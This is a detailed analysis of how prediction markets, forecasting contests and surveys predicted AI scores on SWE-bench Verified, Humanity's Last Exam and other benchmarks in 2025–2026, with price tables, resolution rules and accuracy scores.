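Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench* resolved NO on 1 January 2025, but it would have resolved YES if it had covered SWE-bench Verified instead of the original set of tasks. The best score on Verified in December 2024 was about 62%, according to Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*. The contract's creator had asked traders whether to switch to Verified, and offered to keep the original set if most of them preferred it. Little was at stake, as only 16 people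 had traded and the most successful made 41 mana.

Manifold also had sets of threshold contracts on SWE-bench. One set, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench assistance, by 2025?*, covered the assisted category, in which models receive the files that need changing. In September 2024, traders gave a 46% chance of a score of at least 40% by the end of the year, and a 16% chance of at least 80%. The 16% price was high with little more than three months left. The outcome in that category is unclear, so the record can't include these prices.

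Traders priced some contracts carelessly in a longer-running Manifold set, *AI resolves at least X% on SWE-bench without any assistance, by 2028?* It opened when the best unassisted score was 1.96%. The contracts on 4% and 8% paid out after the start-up Cognition reported that its coding agent, Devin, had resolved 13.86% of issues. By April 2025, traders put the chance of reaching 50% at 95% and the chance of reaching 60% at 97%, even though any score that reaches 60% also reaches 50%. Anyone who traded on the mismatch would have made a certain profit of about 2%, but might have had to wait more than two years for it. Traders also put the chance of reaching 95% at 89%, although OpenAI had warned that some tasks in the original SWE-bench might be impossible.

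### When would models reach 75% and 90%?

Models reached 75% on SWE-bench Verified sooner than Metaculus forecasters expected. On 22 February 2025, the median forecast for *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), based on nine people, was 29 July. The question resolved to 12 June, almost seven weeks earlier.

The February forecast was more pessimistic than its median suggests. A quarter of the probability was on dates before 23 February, the day after the forecast, so nearly all of that quarter was on dates that had already passed without a model reaching 75%. Presumably some forecasters hadn't updated their estimates. Removing that probability and scaling up the rest moves the median to roughly January 2026, about seven months after a model actually reached 75%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a guess about the shape of the distribution between the published percentiles.

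By contrast, forecasters expected models to reach 90% too early. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) had a median of 21 September 2025 from 13 forecasters, less than eight weeks after the published median for 75%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. A leaderboard kept by the software vendor Steel lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 93.9% by May 2026. If that score is right, models took between about six and a half and eleven months to go from 75% to 90%.

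### The end-2025 bucket market

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* was a companion to its FrontierMath bucket market. It had the same resolution source, AI Digest, and the same limits on repeated attempts and computing costs. Its rules also allowed AI Digest to adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that contamination had raised it substantially.

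The available prices come from the cash version on 12 February 2025, when Manifold closed it, and from Manifold's play-money version on 29 October.

| Range of the best score | Cash, 12 February 2025 | Play money, 29 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 53–60% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 60–70% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 70–75% | 8% | 3% |
| 75–85% | 24% | 59% |
| 85–90% | 29% | 31% |
| 90–100% | 29% | 5% |

Epoch AI reported in its review of the 2025 forecasts that AI Digest's final figure was 80.9%. The 75–85% range should therefore have paid out in the play-money version, but the payout is unconfirmed.

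The next table shows the probability that traders gave to a score below each boundary, calculated from prices rescaled to add up to 100%. It also shows the squared errors that make up the ranked probability score.

| Boundary | Final score below it? | Chance, February | Squared error | Chance, October | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 5% | 0.002 | 1% | 0.000 |
| 70% | No | 11% | 0.012 | 2% | 0.000 |
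| 75% | No | 19% | 0.035 | 5% | 0.002 |
| 85% | Yes | 43% | 0.330 | 64% | 0.130 |
| 90% | Yes | 71% | 0.082 | 95% | 0.003 |
| Sum | | | 0.46 | | 0.14 |

Dividing by the five boundaries gives ranked probability scores of 0.09 for February and 0.03 for October, where lower is better. Equal probabilities on all six ranges would have scored 0.11, so traders did slightly better than that in February and much better in October. The FrontierMath market scored 0.21 and 0.18 on the same scale.

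Most of the improvement came from traders lowering the probability they gave to very high scores. The boundaries at 85% and 90% account for about 0.28 of the 0.33 fall in the summed error. The rest came from the three lower boundaries, where the answer was nearly common knowledge by October. If AI Digest accepted the score that had settled the Metaculus question in June, the record was already in the 75–85% range, and a trader only had to bet that it would stay there for two more months. Traders still put the chance of a score of 85% or more at 36%, and were still expecting a larger jump than the one that came.

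The February prices are weak evidence of what traders in general believed. Only 15 people had traded in the cash version, for a total of 314 sweepcash, worth about $314 before fees. One of them complained on Manifold that traders could bet only pennies. The 53–60% range still cost 5 cents, although the official leaderboard had shown a score of 62.2% in December. That range could have been correct only if the score were disqualified, and the chance of that was surely well below 5%. The October prices came from 51 traders using a different currency, so part of the change may reflect who was trading.

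But other forecasts from February 2025 were even higher. Between 9 and 17 February, ten people in a group run by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team answered the same question in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025). Their median was 94.2%, compared with 88% in AI Digest's own survey. The middle half of the group's distribution ran from 90.5% to 96.9%, and the result was more than 13 points below the group's median.

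A smaller group of five forecasters on Metaculus had come much closer on 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3. Their median was 79.8%, about a point below the result. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows the estimate at 77.3%, up 12 points in a week, probably in the same month. Five people are too few to show that forecasters became worse over the winter, but their accurate estimate shows that a figure near 80% was a reasonable forecast given the evidence at the time.

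Traders in Manifold's separate market on the top score of 2025 were also too optimistic, for longer. At some point before August, probably around the middle of the year, 17 traders had produced these prices:

| Range of the top score | Price, probably mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 1.3% |
| 70–84% | 37% |
| 85–95% | 54% |
| Above 95% | 7% |

The average implied by the prices was 85.4%. Unlike AI Digest's rules, the resolution rules relied on official announcements and excluded ensembles, which combine several systems. An outcome of 80.9% would fall in the 70–84% range and give these prices a ranked probability score of 0.13, about the same as assigning equal probabilities to the four ranges.

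Some traders in this market discussed easy profits openly on Manifold. By 3 August, one had pointed out that the lowest range was still trading at 6%, although a system built on Claude 4 Opus had scored 73.2% on the official leaderboard on 22 May. In the autumn, another argued that the best score had risen only from about 71% to about 74% since o3, and that there was no reason to expect an 11-point leap in the next three months. That trader was right, as the record rose again before the end of the year but stayed below 85%.

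### Why forecasts were too high

Epoch AI looked at the explanations people gave with their forecasts in AI Digest's survey. Some thought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were especially suited to coding tasks. Some pointed out that laboratories tuned their models for this test. Others reasoned that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly through the middle of the range and then level off near the top. Because o3 had already scored 71.7%, they expected the test to be nearly saturated within a year.

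After the o3 result, rapid progress looked steadier than it was. OpenAI had reported 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, so the best announced score rose by 38.5 points in about four months, then by 9.2 points over the following year. The 2025 models reduced the share of unsolved tasks from 28.3% to 19.1%, or by about a third. The survey's median of 88% would have required a reduction of more than half.

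A trader who watched the official leaderboard would have seen the slowdown early. One wrote on Manifold that the top listed score had jumped from 54.2% to 62.2% in December 2024 and gained only a couple of points in January. A later comment reported no improvement for more than two months, and the person who posted it had bought a little YES on the 60–70% range. The leaderboard was useful for judging the pace of progress, but it lacked o3's announced score, so anyone who used it as the starting point would have begun about ten points too low. Another trader wrote that 75% was either already possible in private or a couple of months of engineering away, without any new model. The June result supports that view.

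Laboratories tried hard to raise their scores. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic often put SWE-bench Verified first in its model announcements and that some people's jobs involved improving results on it. Anthropic led at the end of 2025, and Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* resolved in its favor on 31 January 2026, after trading at 95%. But laboratories had also been working on the test before o3, so the 71.7% starting point already reflected their efforts. A forecaster predicting a faster rise would have needed a reason to expect the same efforts to become more productive.

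Faulty tasks are another possible explanation. If some tests reject correct repairs, even a perfect programmer cannot score 100%. One Manifold trader argued that the best score would probably exceed 90% if 3% of the tasks were faulty, but probably wouldn't if 7% were. This could justify a low price for the 90–100% range, but a final score of 80.9% is harder to explain this way.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores to 80%, because separate analyses had estimated that 5–10% of tasks contained errors. In Epoch's own tests, models had solved 87% of the tasks at least once, six points above the record score. OpenAI's later audit made it more plausible that faulty tasks had limited scores. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.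 Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so subtracting them would leave a ceiling of about 84%, just above the 2025 result.

Scores from 2026 rule out a fixed ceiling at that level. Vals AI, an independent model-testing company, lists seven models at 95% or higher in its *SWE-bench Verified* results (2026). A model can pass a faulty test if it happens to write the particular repair the test accepts, which may be more likely if it saw the original repair in training. Faulty tests could therefore have slowed progress in 2025 without making higher scores impossible.

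Vals AI also groups the 500 tasks by how long each would take a human, so its results show which tasks models were failing. Every model in the table below used the same minimal scaffold.

| Estimated human time | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 100% |
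| All tasks | 500 | 76.4% | 97.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 tied with Gemini 3 Pro for the highest score among the late-2025 models on this scaffold. More than half of its failures were on tasks that would take a person between 15 minutes and an hour, so the hardest tasks were not the main obstacle. A later model solved most of the tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that the 2025 models weren't good enough yet, although the later model's improvement could also be due to greater exposure to the answers.

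Forecasters who expected the test to be nearly exhausted correctly predicted where scores were going but expected them to get there too soon. Even Jonas Vollmer, who placed 10th out of 413 in AI Digest's survey, expected too much progress, which made SWE-bench Verified his worst question relative to other forecasters, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI thought that chance might partly explain the miss and that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of it.

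### 2026: reaching 95%

By the end of 2025, traders had become cautious about the last part of the climb. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* covers SWE-bench Verified and pays on the year in which a fully automated system first reaches that score. Its prices changed sharply over the next five months:

| Year | 13 December 2025 | 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 1.2% |
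| 2026 | 41% | 82% |
| 2027 | 23% | 7% |
| 2028–2032, combined | 32% | about 10% |

Only five people had traded by December. The prices for the years 2028 to 2032 were each 6% or 7%, which look more like uncorrected prices than a separate judgement about each year. Eight people had traded by May, when the price of 2025 was still above 1%, more than four months after that year had ended.

The scores now clearly support an answer of 2026. As of 1 September, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all on the minimal scaffold. The market's rules accept a paper, an official leaderboard entry or "another credible source", and set no limit on computing power. Vals AI's results would probably qualify if the person resolving the market considers the company credible.

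The market was still open on Manifold on 9 May, and no settlement has come to light since, so it does not yet count as a resolved contract. If it resolves to 2026, the December price of 41% would have a Brier score of 0.35 and the May price of 82% a score of 0.03. The December traders would then have been too pessimistic, ten months after another small group had been too optimistic about the same test. Both groups were trading close to a turning point, the earlier one just after an exceptional gain and the December one just after a year of slower gains.

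A high record score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't settle contracts on individual models. Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* traded at 61% on 9 May. An automated trading account had bought YES at 36% in mid-March, on the grounds that the model already scored 82.1% and that better scaffolds or a minor update could add the remaining points. Vals AI later scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 79.6% on its own scaffold, while seven other models reached 95%. The contract runs until the end of the year and resolves NO if the benchmark is renamed or significantly changed before the model passes 85%.

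The automated account's reasoning would not work for Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) achieve over 50% resolution rate*, which counts only the model's first published results and ignores gains from later training. Traders in that contract have to forecast how good the model will be on release, while traders in the Sonnet contract can also profit from months of later work by other people.

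## How well did markets forecast scores on Humanity's Last Exam?

When Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of its questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 about 8%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). The scores were low partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. Contributors submitted more than 70,000, and only the 13,000 that several leading models got wrong went on to human review, according to the exam's official leaderboard page by Phan and colleagues. The organisers had not filtered the questions against later models, so a forecaster could expect scores to rise quickly at first.

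On 10 April 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) listed one model at 18.8% and all others below 10%. OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web, had already answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly in February. Frank Downing of the investment firm ARK Invest told Fortune (2025) that even such gains could look tiny in time if later models improved as fast as earlier ones had on previous academic tests. Traders seem to have expected similarly fast improvement.

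### The best score of 2025

Manifold had two play-money markets on the best score of 2025. Both used Scale AI's leaderboard as their main resolution source and counted only scores on the full exam, including the questions with images. One of them, *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, was a set of threshold contracts.

| Best score above | 25 May 2025 | 6 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | no longer listed |
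| 25% | 93% | no longer listed |
| 50% | 55% | 11% |
| 75% | 18% | 5% |
| 90% | 6% | 1.4% |

In May, 55 people had traded on the Manifold market, and its page showed an expected best score of 53.8%, nearly three times the official record from six weeks earlier. By December, 108 people had traded and the two lowest thresholds had disappeared, presumably because moderators had resolved them early. By then the page showed an impossible expected score of −16%, so the prices for individual thresholds are a better guide.

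The other market, Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*, split the possible scores into ten ranges. The table combines some of these ranges.

| Range of the best score | 24 May 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 20–30% | 15% | 6% |
| 30–40% | 22% | 13% |
| 40–50% | 20% | 22% |
| 50–60% | 13% | 22% |
| 60–70% | 9% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 6% | 10% |
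| 80–100% | 9% | 9% |

The two markets' prices were inconsistent in May. In the range market, the ranges from 50% upwards cost 37 cents together, while the threshold market put the chance of a score above 50% at 55%. A trader who bought all of those ranges, and NO on the threshold contract for 45 cents, would have spent 82 cents for a payout of $1, as long as both markets settled on the same score. But the threshold market could be settled using "other credible sources" as well as Scale's leaderboard, while the range market used other sources only if the leaderboard was out of date. If a laboratory claimed 55% and Scale measured 45%, the trader could lose both bets.

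Over the summer, traders in Manifold's bucket market raised their median estimate from about 44% to about 53%. By August, prices implied a 57% chance of a score of at least 50%. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy may have been the reason. On 9 July, xAI reported that the model scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.), a figure also listed by There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. The top score on the official leaderboard on 7 August was much lower, at 25.3% for GPT-5.

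Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, had the best official score of the year, 37.5% on Scale's leaderboard. The Center for AI Safety, the exam's other organiser, keeps its own leaderboard, where the model still led with 38.3% on 2 February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Both scores fall in the 30–40% range. Contracts on that range had cost 22 cents in May and 13 cents in August.

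If that range paid, the ranked probability score (lower is better) was 0.07 for the May prices and 0.13 for the August prices. The traders' forecast therefore got worse over ten weeks, and by August it was slightly less accurate than equal probabilities on all ten ranges, which would have scored 0.12.

However, the August result depends on which score counted. The Independent reported that Google had also claimed 41% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more expensive mode. If that claim or xAI's had counted, the 40–50% range would have paid and the August prices would have scored 0.06. The rules favour Scale's figure. The market's creator, after noticing that they were building up a large position, had changed the rules to rely on a consensus of reliable sources or moderators instead of their own judgement. The final payouts in both markets are unconfirmed.

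Neither claim would have changed the threshold market's result at 50%. The May price of 55% has a Brier score of 0.30, and the December price of 11% has one of 0.01. The December forecast was fairly easy, because by 6 December Gemini 3 Pro's score was public and less than four weeks remained.

Metaculus forecasters also overestimated the score. An early copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI on the full* (2025) shows 14 forecasters with a median of 64.6% and a middle half from 50.6% to 75.1%. A later copy shows 24 forecasters and an estimate of 55.4%. Neither copy is dated, but the question opened on 18 March 2025. The later estimate was about 18 points above Scale's figure, and even the lower quartile of the earlier forecast was 13 points above it.

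The most extreme price came from one of the smallest markets. On 16 April 2025, the 12 traders in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* put the chance of a score of 85% or higher before 2026 at 26%. Five weeks later, traders in the larger bucket market gave a score of 80% or more a 9% chance. At least one person in that larger market had complained that an expected score of 53.6% seemed "quite high".

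### Gemini 3 and the January deadline

On Polymarket, traders bet real money on whether any Gemini 3 model would reach 30%, 40% or 45% by 31 January 2026. According to Struct's record of the terms, only the score on Scale's leaderboard counted. These terms were stricter than Polymarket's terms for FrontierMath because they did not accept credible reporting as an alternative.

| Threshold | Volume | Traders | Last visible YES trades | Result implied by Scale's 37.5% |
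|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $140,000 | 476 | none shown | YES |
| 40% | $510,000 | 1,052 | about 0.1 cents | NO |
| 45% | $94,000 | 349 | 0.1–0.2 cents | NO |

The prices and volumes come from Struct's pages for the 30%, 40% and 45% contracts, which don't show Polymarket's settlements. The last trades were made when the result was nearly certain. One buyer in the 40% contract spent about $2,770 on NO shares at 99.9 cents each, for a possible profit of less than $3. Sellers at that price gave up a tenth of a cent per share to get their money before settlement.

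Gemini 3 Pro missed the 40% threshold by 62 questions out of 2,500. A lucky answer would have added only 0.04 percentage points, so the outcome depended much more on whether Scale would list another Gemini 3 model in time. Google claimed a score of 41% for one such model, Deep Think, which would have been enough.

Polymarket also sold a combined bet on Google that paid only if, by the same deadline, a Google model led a popular chatbot ranking and Gemini 3 reached 40% on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Struct lists $177,000 in volume and 536 traders. Gemini 3 appears to have missed both score targets, so YES buyers would have lost even if Google had led the ranking.

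Google released its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 19 February, less than three weeks after the deadline. Scale scored it at 46.4%, above all three thresholds.

### The contracts for 30 June 2026

At the end of January, Polymarket opened similar contracts on the models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, again with Scale's leaderboard as the only source. The prices below come from mirror copies, dated 16 May 2026, of Polymarket's *Google Gemini score on Humanity’s Last Exam by June 30?* (2026) and its counterparts for GPT and Claude. A dash means the page showed no such contract.

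| Threshold | Google Gemini | OpenAI GPT | Anthropic Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | – | 100% |
| 35% | – | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 45% | 100% | – | 18% |
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 9% |
| 55% | 27% | – | 4% |
| 60% | 6% | – | – |

The contracts priced at 100% were no longer forecasts, because models had already passed those score thresholds, but they still make up much of the reported volume. About half of the $283,400 that Polymarket shows for Claude was on the 30% and 35% contracts, and the $312,088 for Gemini also includes thresholds already passed. The $23,124 for GPT covers only the 50% contract. Struct lists another $66,000 for GPT at 35%, so someone comparing the three totals would underestimate how much people had traded on GPT.

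Prices on the unsettled thresholds swung widely within days. YES on GPT reaching 50% fell from about 58 cents on 12 May to about 28 cents on 21 May, according to single trades listed by Struct, most of them for less than $50. YES on Gemini reaching 50% rose from around 45 cents in early May to between 67 and 70 cents by 13 May. In the Gemini 55% contract on Struct, YES rose from 6 cents to 62 cents in about five days, but the trade at 62 cents was worth less than a dollar, and the price was back at 6 cents by mid-June.

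On 8 June, the prices of contracts on Claude's score were all within five points of their May levels. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55% on Humanity’s Last* listed them at 23% for a score of at least 45%, 8% for at least 50% and 4% for at least 55%.

It is not known how Polymarket settled the undecided contracts, but Scale's later results rule out several outcomes. In autumn 2026, the top model on Scale's leaderboard for the exam had 54.8%, and the next best had 46.5%. Unless Scale had withdrawn an earlier score, no model had reached 55% by June, so the contracts at 55% and 60% should have resolved NO. Only one model was above 50%, so at most one of the three contracts at 50% can have paid out. The prices of those three added up to 98%, so traders expected about one of them to pay out.

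Traders favoured Gemini, although even Google's Deep Think had scored below 50% in February, as Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported. Polymarket's contract description mentioned a possible preview of Gemini 4 before the deadline, but Google did not announce the model until 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). The contract on Gemini reaching 50% therefore probably resolved NO, though another Gemini model could have reached that score in time. A NO would give the May price of 62% a Brier score of 0.38.

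### Waiting for a listing

A contract of this kind pays YES only if a laboratory releases a good enough model and the leaderboard lists it before the deadline. The wait between release and listing varies widely. GPT-5 was on Scale's leaderboard on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it, which suggests that Scale had access beforehand. Grok 4 was still missing that day, four weeks after xAI had announced its results. It later appeared on an official board with a score of 24.5%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*.

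Some of the wait arises because the organisers run the exam themselves. Scale gives a model every public question, using its own prompts, and has another model compare the answers with the key. The Center for AI Safety also tests the models on its dashboard itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A laboratory's announcement therefore doesn't change these boards until the organisers have access to the model and have tested it. That can take months for a mode like Deep Think, which Google had announced in November. Gemini 3 Pro was still at the top of the Center for AI Safety's board in February.

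On 16 April, Anthropic reported a score of 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to There's An AI For That. That would have been enough for the June contract on Claude reaching 45%, yet YES cost 18 cents a month later and 23 cents after nearly eight weeks. Either Scale had not listed the model or it had measured a lower score. Polymarket's description credited Opus 4.7 with 30.8% and said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "already posted" 64.7%. Traders still priced a Claude score of 55% at 4 cents, evidently because they had noticed that the 64.7% was not on Scale's leaderboard. A newcomer who relied on the description would have expected those 4-cent shares to pay a dollar.

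The effect of a delay depends on how much time the contract has left. Suppose a laboratory releases a new flagship model every g days on average, at unpredictable times, and the leaderboard takes d days to list it. With T days left, and T greater than d, the chance that at least one new flagship is listed in time is:

P = 1 − e^(−(T − d)/g)

The table uses an assumed average of 120 days between releases. Google released Gemini 3 Pro about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about three months after that.

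| Wait for a listing | Contract with 45 days left | Contract with a year left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 95% |
| 14 days | 23% | 95% |
| 28 days | 13% | 94% |

A four-week wait more than halves the chance for the short contract and barely changes it for the long one. To get the price of YES, a trader would still have to multiply this chance by the probability that the new model passes the threshold. If that probability were 60%, the 45-day contract would be worth 19 cents with no wait and 8 cents with a four-week wait.

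On 16 May, also with 45 days left, the Gemini 50% contract cost 62 cents. The table's assumptions justify a price of at most 31 cents, so the people buying at 62 must have expected a particular release within weeks. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash around 19 May, but its reported score was only 40.2%, according to Octagon's *Highest score on Humanity's Last Exam before Dec 31, 2026?* (2026). That disappointing score may help explain why the Gemini 55% contract had fallen so far by mid-June.

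The official record hardly moves between model releases. It rose from 25.3% in August 2025 to 37.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 46.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it remained in mid-May 2026. Over a six-week contract, the record is therefore more likely to stay flat or jump by about ten points than to gain the two or three points a month that a smooth line through those scores would suggest.

### Kalshi's contracts for the end of 2026

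Kalshi's contracts have a longer deadline and cover language models from any laboratory. Octagon, an aggregator that adds machine-written commentary, recorded the following prices on 21 May 2026. No Kalshi page with these prices was found. A "bid" is the highest price a buyer is offering for YES, and an "ask" is the lowest price a seller will accept.

| Score of at least | Bid and ask | Last price | Volume |
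|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83–84 cents | 87 cents | $350 |
| 55% | 62–63 cents | 63 cents | $8.73 |
| 60% | 55–56 cents | 56 cents | $17.32 |
| 65% | 39–40 cents | 39 cents | $7.96 |
| 70% | 30–31 cents | no trades | $0 |
| 75% | 19–20 cents | 21 cents | $166 |
| 80% | 14–15 cents | 11 cents | $350 |
| 85% | 6–7 cents | 6 cents | $620 |
| 90% | 6–7 cents | 7 cents | $751 |

The whole set had attracted less than $2,300. The bids and asks are a better guide than the last prices, some of which came from a handful of trades. The last prices make reaching 90% look more likely than reaching 85%, but the two contracts have the same quotes. Octagon's summary puts the chance of reaching 70% at zero because nobody had traded that contract. The quotes imply a median best score of about 62% by the end of the year, roughly 15 points above the record in May.

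Forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a site without trading, had started out similar in February. The first few forecasters gave a 66% chance that the score would be at least 55% by 18 December and ruled out any score below 50%.

According to Octagon, Kalshi settles its contracts using a page run by the Center for AI Safety and closes a contract early if a model reaches the threshold. Its rules also prohibit trading by the source's employees and by anyone with important non-public information, which would include an unlisted score. Laboratories' claims do not count on their own. The website There's An AI For That lists a self-reported 54.0% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, but Kalshi's 50% contract was still trading a month later.

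None of the nine contracts is known to have settled early, so all nine count as open. The 50% contract is the most likely to have closed since May, because the highest score Scale had recorded by the autumn was 54.8%, and the Center for AI Safety's figure for Gemini 3 Pro was within a point of Scale's figure for the same model. Higher scores exist, but on different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests models on the text-only questions, scored Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in August, and Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* shows 60.6% on a separate "Diamond" version of the exam.

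On the full exam, the top model on Scale's leaderboard was five correct answers short of Kalshi's 55% threshold. The margin of error on its score is almost two percentage points either way, so a separate run by the Center for AI Safety could put the same model above the threshold.

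## Did surveys and forecasting contests do better than markets?

The most direct comparison comes from the winter of 2024–25. AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, surveyed several hundred people about scores on five tests, and Manifold opened markets on the same questions. Market prices from early 2025 are available for four of them. The survey's median was closer to the final score on two tests, and the market's median on the other two.

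Forecasters had been entering contests on AI tests since 2021. In the early ones, they expected much slower progress than they got.

### Earlier contests on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four tests as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most prominent tests were MATH, a set of contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate level. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

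| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version (resisting doctored images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, models had almost reached the score that forecasters expected for 2025. The Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and its result happened to come out on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

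Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were simply not trying. Prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. But he had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one models reached in 2022.

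Forecasts for the following year were better. By June 2023, the record scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his July 2022 forecasts, and that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put almost no probability on the MMLU result. Steinhardt noted that he was judging from only two results. Metaculus didn't stay ahead. In February 2025, its median forecast for FrontierMath was 25 points too high.

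One participant in Hypermind's contest commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before it was public. The contest's MMLU forecast therefore lacked input from the best-informed person known to have taken part. Another commenter replied that prediction markets should encourage people to trade on such knowledge, and a third objected that doing so would break a duty to the company that had shared it.

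The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, with 169 participants, between June and October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, some participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

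| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These are presumably the chances of a result at least as good as the real one. If so, an accurate group would average about 50% over many questions, because half the results would beat its median. Both groups averaged far less. Four related questions are not enough to measure their bias precisely, but all eight probabilities were too low. The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

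Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which are easy to forecast with such rules. The questions about AI scores fit neither description, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the rules would forecast benchmarks.

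### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after the data were filtered (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The organisers recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have drawn in their followers.

The respondents were unrepresentative of AI experts. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

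All questions were optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each of the five questions about tests. The published forecast for each test is the median of the respondents' own median forecasts. Respondents could also add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
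|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, has seven machine-learning problems and uses a different scale. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a model that beats the expert scores above 1.

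Four of the five median forecasts were too low and one was too high. The misses on FrontierMath and RE-Bench were tiny, though the RE-Bench figure is uncertain because it comes from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and too little on OSWorld and especially Cybench.

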